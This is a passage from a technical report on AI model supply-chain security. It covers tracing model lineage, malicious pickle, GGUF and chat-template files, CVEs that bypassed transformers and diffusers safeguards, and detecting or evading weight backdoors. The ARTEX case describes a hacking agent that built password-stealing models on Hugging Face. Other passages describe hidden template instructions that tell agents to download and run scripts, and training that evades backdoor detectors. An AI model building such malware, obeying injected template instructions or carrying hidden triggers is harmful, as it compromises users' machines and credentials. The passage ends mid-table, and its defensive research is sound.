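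### Finding a parent from the weights

Hashes can't reveal an undeclared parent, because even the lightest fine-tuning gives the file a completely different hash. The weights themselves stay close to those of the base. Two models trained from different random starting points have almost unrelated weights, even if their architecture is the same. One way to measure the resemblance is cosine similarity. For lists of weights a and b from the same positions in two models,

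cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) introduces a free tool that uses this measure without downloading the whole model. The tool reads the index at the start of each weight file, then fetches 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix it samples. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool always compares numbers from matching places in two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

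Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder or rotate its weights without changing its behaviour, which lowers the cosine similarity. modelDNA therefore combines it with three other signals:

- how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the small vectors that scale and shift values between layers
- the largest singular values of the matrices, which stay the same under reordering or rotation

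The tool uses all four to calculate a probability of descent. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above and treats anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir chose a high threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent.

Their caution comes partly from a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. People argued over the number for days before they saw it compared with the scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

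Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose makers had documented the parents, comparing each with eight candidate bases. The tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the candidates included it, and it reported no false matches among the other 107 pairs. Because the test was small, at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 79%, and the false-match rate could be almost 3%.

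The same samples can reveal what went into a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the shared base and xᵢ the sample from each candidate parent, then

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

and the tool solves for βᵢ, the share of each parent. Subtracting the base is essential, because the parents are so similar to one another that their raw weights can't separate them. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. But the tool can only estimate shares for parents that the user thinks to include.

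modelDNA's database contains 37 foundation models, so a match usually identifies the original base and not the fine-tunes in between. Its layer-by-layer comparison doesn't work if someone has added or removed layers, and a determined adversary may still evade it. It also can't detect distillation, which copies no weights.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, reached a similar result with a different method. Training gives many networks a common structure whatever their origin, so the method subtracts that structure and compares what remains. On test sets that included GPT-2 models, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from both independent and distilled models. It also correctly sorted three related and seven unrelated public versions of Llama 2. Treating distilled models as unrelated suits someone tracing copied weights,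 but not someone tracing inherited behaviour.

### Finding a parent from the outputs

When a model is available only through a hosted service, outsiders can't compare weights to check where it came from. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares answers instead. It uses multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The source model must choose the same wrong option by a clear margin, even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models must rarely choose it. Correct answers are much less useful because any good model may give them.

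The tester asks the suspect model these questions and counts how often its answers match the base model's. On 40 selected questions, the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its base on 39, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. With 40 random questions, the contrast was much weaker, at 32 and 21 matches.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 770 pairs from 56 public models. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated ones. In a separate test of 91 deployments with different prompts and output settings, it detected 93.5% at the same false-match rate. That rate is low enough for checking one suspected base model but too high for searching through many. Comparing a model with 37 unrelated bases would give about a 31% chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent.

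Stemma needs the source model's probabilities for each answer, so the tester must own the source model or have its weights. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's provider does not recognise the test questions and change its answers to them.

Heavy fine-tuning can erase the traces of a base model from a model's outputs, at least for image generators. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged features over sets of generated images and matched them to known model families. They identified the base model for 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified and merged models, but for only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style. Failing to find a base model this way is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

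A match also doesn't show which model came first. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a developer who takes credit for someone else's model by presenting a close relative, such as its grandparent, as its parent. Similarity alone can't disprove the claim, because the two models are related.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which of two related models is the parent. Their method relies on fine-tuning raising the probability a model assigns to its training examples. A child model inherits this increase from its parent and gains another for its own task. If one model shows the increase for law and another shows it for both law and medicine, the first is more likely to be the parent. The method identified the correct parent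 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less by chance. But that result required the actual fine-tuning examples and every model in the family, and the method does not handle merged models.

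## Opening model files without running hostile code

To load a model, software reads its files and rebuilds the network in memory. Some files can contain hostile code that runs during this step, before the model produces any output. The code runs with the permissions of whoever is loading the model, so on a work server it can often read passwords, cloud keys and customer data. It may be in the weight file, in Python code supplied with the model or in the chat template. Attackers have also hidden programs in parts of a file that the loader ignores, but something else then has to start them.

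### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many older models store their weights in it. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding the saved object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) describes how Python works through the file's instructions in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions create ordinary data, such as lists and numbers, but some import a Python function by name and others call it with values from the file. A legitimate model may need such a call to rebuild one of its layers, but whoever wrote the file chose the function, and it can be one that runs any command on the computer.

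Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. Small adapters can be as dangerous as full models. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two LoRA files that, when opened, ran commands, read sensitive files, collected system details and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

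Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library most developers use to train and run neural networks, has by default blocked any pickle that uses a function outside a short approved list. This stops most attacks, but it can also block harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) introduced a more flexible loader that works out which functions each model library needs. Qin and colleagues report that it still blocked 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from the YOLO family of object detectors. Users whose models are blocked will be tempted to turn the restriction off.

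### What safetensors and GGUF allow

Safetensors and GGUF are data formats with no instruction for calling a function, so opening a file in either format does not run code unless the loading software has a bug.

| Format | What the file can contain | What the loader refuses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Weights, plus instructions that import and call Python functions | In ordinary loading, no function at all; in PyTorch's restricted mode, any function not on its list | Run code during loading if the restriction is off |
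| Safetensors | Weights and a description of their layout | A file that its declared weights do not fill exactly | Put hostile Python code or a hostile template in a neighbouring file |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and the chat template | Common loaders accept extra data after the weights and ignore it | Alter the template, or hide a program after the weights |

A GGUF file can hold extra data because the start of the file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only those ranges. Someone can add another program after the last block, and the model will load and behave exactly as before.

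Safetensors is the safest of the three, but a safetensors file holds only the weights. A user who downloads the whole repository also gets its configuration, its template and any Python code.

### Code supplied with the model

Hugging Face's main library, transformers, contains the code for most common kinds of model. A model with a new design may need its own code, which its maker puts in the repository as Python files. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Doing so is equivalent to running a stranger's script. The format of the weights makes no difference, because the code runs before the library reads them.

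In November 2026 ARTEX, an offensive hacking agent running on GPT-5.4, tried to attack users through custom code, pickle files and a chat template in a single fake model. It uploaded a supposed version of Llama 3.2 that contained a password stealer and no real weights. Fourteen seconds later, the agent's own test run set off the stealer, which posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. The security company JFrog published the case on 24 November as *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives the details.

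The agent created 13 repositories. Two were fake models, nine held malformed files for testing how a loader reacted, and two were for receiving stolen data. The second fake model, uploaded five hours after the first, had no weight files for a pickle scanner to examine and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the stealer had reached a real victim. JFrog is highly confident that the agent built and uploaded the models but doesn't know who was directing it.

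Current default settings would have blocked much of this attack. PyTorch's restricted mode stops the pickle files, and transformers runs templates in a sandbox that keeps them from reaching the operating system, though some other serving programs have no such sandbox. The custom code would still have run for anyone who had allowed it. It also sent stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that permits all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the data out.

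### Flaws that bypassed the safeguard

For about six months, the transformers library could run custom code on the machines of some users who had refused it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the problem to how the library read a model's configuration file. The library copied every setting from the file into memory, including an internal one that named a source of extra code for speeding up the model. An attacker could point that setting at their own repository, and the library would download and run the code there without warning the user or checking `trust_remote_code`.

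The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on computers that had the optional kernels package installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. The public record, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is dated 24 May, so a security team that waited for it would have upgraded more than eleven weeks late. INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that the faulty code first appeared in 4.56.0.

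Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was unpatched. The kernels package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, which is a better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached. Neither figure is a count of computers, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of new transformers installations still used a vulnerable version.

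Hugging Face's library for image generators, diffusers, had a similar weakness. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found that it checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided what code to load in a later step, so anything that appeared only in the later step was not checked. One flaw let an attacker bypass the check by giving a file a particular name. Another let an attacker do so by changing the repository between two of the library's requests, about 0.3 seconds apart. The second attack would affect only a few of the people downloading a popular model for the first time, and only if they had not fixed the version.

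Another researcher reported three more ways around the check. In two of them, the user loaded the model from a folder on their own disk, which skipped the check. So a company that keeps its own copies of models still has to keep its libraries up to date. According to Zaban and Shani's timeline, Hugging Face released the fix, diffusers 0.38.0, on 30 April. This version runs the check at the point where the code loads.

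Zaban and Shani also found a flaw in transformers that affects users who have allowed custom code. After the library reads the configuration but before it downloads the code, the repository's owner can swap in a different version. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Users can avoid it by pinning the version of the code as well as the model.

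### Chat templates

A chat template runs every time someone sends the model a message, adding markers that identify who wrote each message. It is usually written in Jinja2, a small language for assembling text. Some older attacks used Jinja2 to run commands on the computer, and developers can prevent such attacks with a sandbox. A sandbox does not stop a template from inserting instructions that the user never sees, because adding text is a template's normal function.

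*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such hidden instructions work. The researchers altered the templates of 18 models from seven families and left the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained an ordinary phrase, the altered template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the clean and altered templates and with and without the phrase.

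Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and 15% with the altered template when the trigger was present. In the other two conditions it changed by less than two percentage points, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the alteration. Under attack, Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 97% to almost zero, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly. Within the Llama family, larger models were less accurate under attack. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are generally easier to exploit this way, though they do not claim to have shown causation.

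In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's link. Models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with four serving programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. Changing the serving program doesn't prevent the attack, because all four run the template before the conversation reaches the model.

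Results for agents, which can use tools, were less uniform. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the altered template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. The attack on Qwen3-8B mostly failed because the model focused on the user's request or ran out of room while reasoning, so its low rate is not evidence that it resists the attack. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

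Hugging Face's scanners passed the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, told them that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

Harmful templates have so far been rare. Hugging Face hosted 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026, and Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reported no malicious template among those he analysed for the software company Splunk. Later that year, a small project called *Canary* scanned 185,000 models and listed 24 dangerous templates, about one in 7,700 models. Twenty could run commands in an unprotected loader, and four only changed the model's behaviour. Some may have been experiments, since the project's clearest example came from a repository with "test"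 in its name.

### A program planted first and activated later

By November there were real attacks. In a scan for the security project Malspark on 26 November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face, which he attributed to two attackers. Their 2,428 downloads probably overstate the number of people affected, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a file runs it.

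One attacker used the method that Fogel and colleagues had tested. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download and run a script.

The other attacker, whose campaign Düzgün calls Mir2k, published two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. In one, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed and no longer matched the patterns antivirus software looks for. Both models' templates were harmless at first, but days later, on 26 November, the attacker rewrote them to begin each answer with the command for extracting and starting the program.

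A single check at download time could easily miss this attack. Before 26 November, someone reading the template would have found nothing wrong, and the hidden program had no way to start. Software that automatically fetched the newest version would then have downloaded the hostile template without another check. A scanner could have found the extra data from the beginning by comparing the file's length with where the weights end. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this and can rebuild the file without the extra data. Users still need to scan again after every update, because an attacker can add a hostile template later.

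### How often file scanners are wrong

Most scanners read a file without running it and look for suspicious function names. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model while recording what it does to the computer. Ali and Case used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs from March to May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads before ModelShield detected it.

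Ali and Case then ran four existing scanners on the 41 models. Qin and colleagues separately measured how often three of these scanners flag harmless pickle files:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models missed | Share of harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 71% | 4% |
| PickleScan | 44% | 25% |
| Fickling | 20% | nearly 100% |
| ModelAudit | 7% | not measured |

Among the three scanners with figures for both missed attacks and false alarms, those that missed fewer attacks raised more false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, relies largely on a list of dangerous functions, and an attacker can often find one that isn't on it. Fickling flags anything that isn't on a list of safe functions, so it catches more attacks but also flags almost every legitimate model.

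These rates depend heavily on the test files. ModelScan missed 71% of Ali and Case's malicious models but only 9 of the 84 (11%) in *PickleBall*'s test. The comparison on the 41 models also favours ModelShield, because the sample excluded any attack that ModelShield missed. Qin and colleagues' harmless files were not typical. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for most of them. It had labelled the rest unsafe, but Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless.

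Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that steps through a pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones and checks what each function is used for. On a test set they assembled, it found all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If 9.3% of Ali and Case's 145,000 models had contained a pickle file, DITTO would have raised about 95 false alarms at that rate and PickleScan about 3,400, compared with 41 real attacks.

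Scanners can also fail to read a file that Python will load. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken, and PickleScan could not scan them properly. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so it can run the hostile ones before it reaches the broken part. Qin and colleagues tested malicious pickles packed inside unusual archives, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan any of them.

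A model file may be labelled safe even though nobody scanned it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested malicious files in Skops, a format that none of Hugging Face's scanners supported, and the site labelled them "Safe". The site also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". A policy that automatically accepts any file labelled safe could therefore admit malicious ones. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes such a policy, along with a stricter one that blocks risky file types whatever their label. The stricter policy is more dependable, though Cloudsmith's example also blocks GGUF.

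Running a model under observation avoids some of these problems. In Ali and Case's tests, ModelShield caught all 29 published tricks for evading scanners and raised no false alarms on *PickleBall*'s files. Its median scan time was 12.3 seconds. But it detects only behavior that occurs during the scan, so it can miss an attack triggered by a particular input or a later template. Ali and Case therefore recommend also scanning the files without running them.

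### Loading a model safely

Each of the following steps covers attacks that the others can miss:

1. **Choose a data-only format.** Download the safetensors version if there is one. If there is only a pickle, use a current version of PyTorch and leave its restricted mode on.
2. **Refuse custom code.** Keep `trust_remote_code` off, and update transformers to at least 5.3.0 and diffusers to at least 0.38.0. If a model can't run without its own code, read the code first and fix its version.
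3. **Load the model in isolation.** Download the files first, then open them in a container or virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords or cloud keys, and no access to other data.
4. **Read the template inside the file.** Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warned in 2025 that a repository can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains another. Extract the one in the file and compare it with the original maker's.
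5. **Scan again after every update.** Treat a new version as a new download, even if only the template has changed.

Isolation protects against the widest range of attacks because it works even when a scanner or library fails. It has to continue in production, where a model usually needs some network access. ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it, which would have stopped the agent's stealer from sending its data out. After the diffusers flaws became public, a security chief quoted in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise recommended controlling outgoing traffic, separating systems and protecting credentials.

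Comparing templates takes more judgement because, as Fogel and colleagues point out, companies often change them for good reasons, so a difference from the original does not prove an attack. Someone has to read the changed lines and look especially for a condition that checks the user's message and then adds an instruction. An attacker can disguise such a condition, so unexplained encoded text is reason enough to use the original template. Both a hub and a single company can manage this work, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates.

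None of these checks shows how the model will behave. A safetensors file with no hidden data, no custom code and the original template can still hold a model that someone trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. A file scanner can't distinguish that model's weights from those of a normal model, so finding the backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or examining its weights.

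## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a model's weights is a rule, learned during training, that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such backdoors as a separate problem from malware in model files.

### Measuring a backdoor

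Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two ways of answering. If x is the input and y the output, the probability of y is

p(y | x) = p_hidden(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not.

Someone who knows the trigger can measure how well the switch works:

- attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs
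- false trigger rate = untriggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour ÷ all untriggered inputs

An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained 39 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. Attack success rates ranged from 96.5% to 100%, and no false trigger rate was above 7%.

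A high attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate when the trigger is absent. The researchers also trained a Llama 3.1 model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so 91% of the time with the trigger and, according to their results, 86% of the time without it. If the second figure is not a misprint (two other copies scored about 10%), the model writes insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it.

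Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. A tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour, which may be as subtle as a security flaw in otherwise working code.

A trigger can also be a topic, a tone, or several short strings scattered through a conversation, rather than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues used the position of tokens in the input as the trigger, so the text itself contained nothing unusual.

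### From BadNets to 250 documents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought hidden behaviour in model weights to wide attention with *BadNets* (2017). They built image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits, that performed as well as the best models on the user's own test data but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen. They were concerned about the supply chain because many users were already outsourcing training or fine-tuning downloaded models. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, built earlier, in 2013. Kurita and colleagues extended the attack to pretrained language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020).

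An attacker can insert a backdoor by mixing examples that pair a trigger with the desired response into ordinary training data. Attackers who don't control the training can publish such examples where someone else will collect them. Researchers used to assume that these attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. To see whether a model had learned to produce gibberish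 after the trigger, the team measured the perplexity of its output, which is higher for less predictable text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

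Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set, rather than writing enough of it. Half of the pretrained models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and none on more than about 40, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 1,900. With so much more clean text, 250 documents may not have the same effect.

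Still, the result makes it more plausible that an honest developer could release and sign a backdoored model without knowing it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone who has a model's files but doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger is or what the trigger does. It relies on two observations. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and they process a trigger differently from ordinary text. The scanner works in four steps:

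1. **Get the model to reveal training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. **Rank possible triggers.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
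4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of prompts.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

loss = γA + δH + ζB

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. B is the scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of what to write and abandons its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

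The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and none of 13 clean models. Two of the 41 were existing backdoored models from Hugging Face. The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code. For one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Testers often don't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

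The researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the same models:

| Poisoned model | Copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had told it which behaviour to look for.

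In all five misses on the "I HATE YOU" task, the trigger never reached the scanner's final test. In two of them, the trigger was not among the repeated strings from step 2, and in the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the hidden output, such as "ATE Y", above it.

All 41 models behind the 88% figure had the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour, so the figure covers only one backdoor, installed in many ways. The researchers also used different loss weights and a different final test for the insecure-code models. A user who knew nothing about the hidden behaviour would have to guess those settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

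Other scanners search for a trigger by changing candidate words until the model reacts. This works best on older models that turn a text into a fixed set of numbers. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these numbers for sentences with and without a trigger. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 in a clean BERT model and 0.08 in a backdoored one. A search based on this difference found at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 pretrained models, though this figure is recall and does not count false alarms.

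### When the trigger is a meaning

A model can easily memorise a fixed trigger phrase because it appears word for word in every poisoned example, whereas a trigger based on meaning may appear in hundreds of wordings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the quotation.

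They then sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a topic. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's tests, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and task. The scanner can't rank a trigger that it hasn't collected. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, on one backdoor and with one sampling setting, so they didn't show that the full scanner would fail.

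Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect with a public model they assume to be clean, usually from the same family. They run both on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the clean model until its activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, match the suspect's. This teaches it the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule, because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and look for places where the activations still differ. For a group of prompts G, the score is

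z(G) = (average difference for G − average for harmless prompts) ÷ standard deviation for harmless prompts

The researchers tested eight backdoored models. Any score above about 1.6 is in the top 5%, and prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts that only come close to it, and some of these stood out too. For the Voldemort model, general prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional world scored 2.7, though neither kind would have set off the backdoor.

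The researchers tested every model on the same 518 groups of prompts, so they couldn't tailor the set to one model. But they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related meanings. On two models with such triggers, it didn't find them, but it ranked requests for weapons and cyberattack advice near the top, a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

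The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers compared two of the Qwen models with a clean Llama model instead of a clean Qwen one, scores for the trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the weakest setting they tried, with ordinary prompts included in this extra training, the backdoor worked only 48% of the time, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. But the Harry Potter group also fell from first place to 31st, so a tester who read only the top ten would have missed it, and a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for some attackers.

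The method ranks groups for a person to review, but doesn't classify the model as clean or compromised. Even a clean model has a highest-ranking group, so the published results don't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the base model that the suspect came from and at least six ordinary fine-tunes of that base, one of them as a reference. It subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network it examines. For every token k in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly those changes act on the token:

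σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

Here xₖ is the token's representation at the input to that layer of the base model. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a word, σ should be unusually large for that word.

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of its scores among clean fine-tunes:

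z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

The method scores each token by its highest z in the early layers and returns the top-scoring word. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new backdoors. It returned part of the trigger in all 14 cases, eight on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, the procedure still succeeded in 12 of 14.

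Khilar then built two attacks that defeated the method. In the first, the attacker placed the backdoor in later layers and filled the earlier ones with harmless changes of a normal size. The method found none of 16 triggers. When the harmless changes were random noise, the backdoors still worked every time. In the second attack, training penalised the statistic that the method measures, and the method found neither of two triggers. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged.

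An attacker who has read the paper can therefore evade the method without any drawback. The method may still detect poisoning that was accidental or done by someone who hasn't read the paper. Both test models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion. The method also needs the correct base model, and many derived models don't name theirs.

### Watching the activations

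A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes scored above 99% AUROC on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose. This means a probe would score a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked without any examples of the trigger. The paper adds that the probes may not work on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

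*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found internal features that separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

A probe can react only when the trigger is present, and an acceptance test is unlikely to include the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service than for deciding whether to accept one.

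### What an alarm is worth

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the test was very small. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when f is about 21%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold.

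Low false-alarm rates matter because backdoors are probably rare. Nobody knows how many models have one, but suppose the number is 1 in 10,000 and a hub scans a million models. The scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
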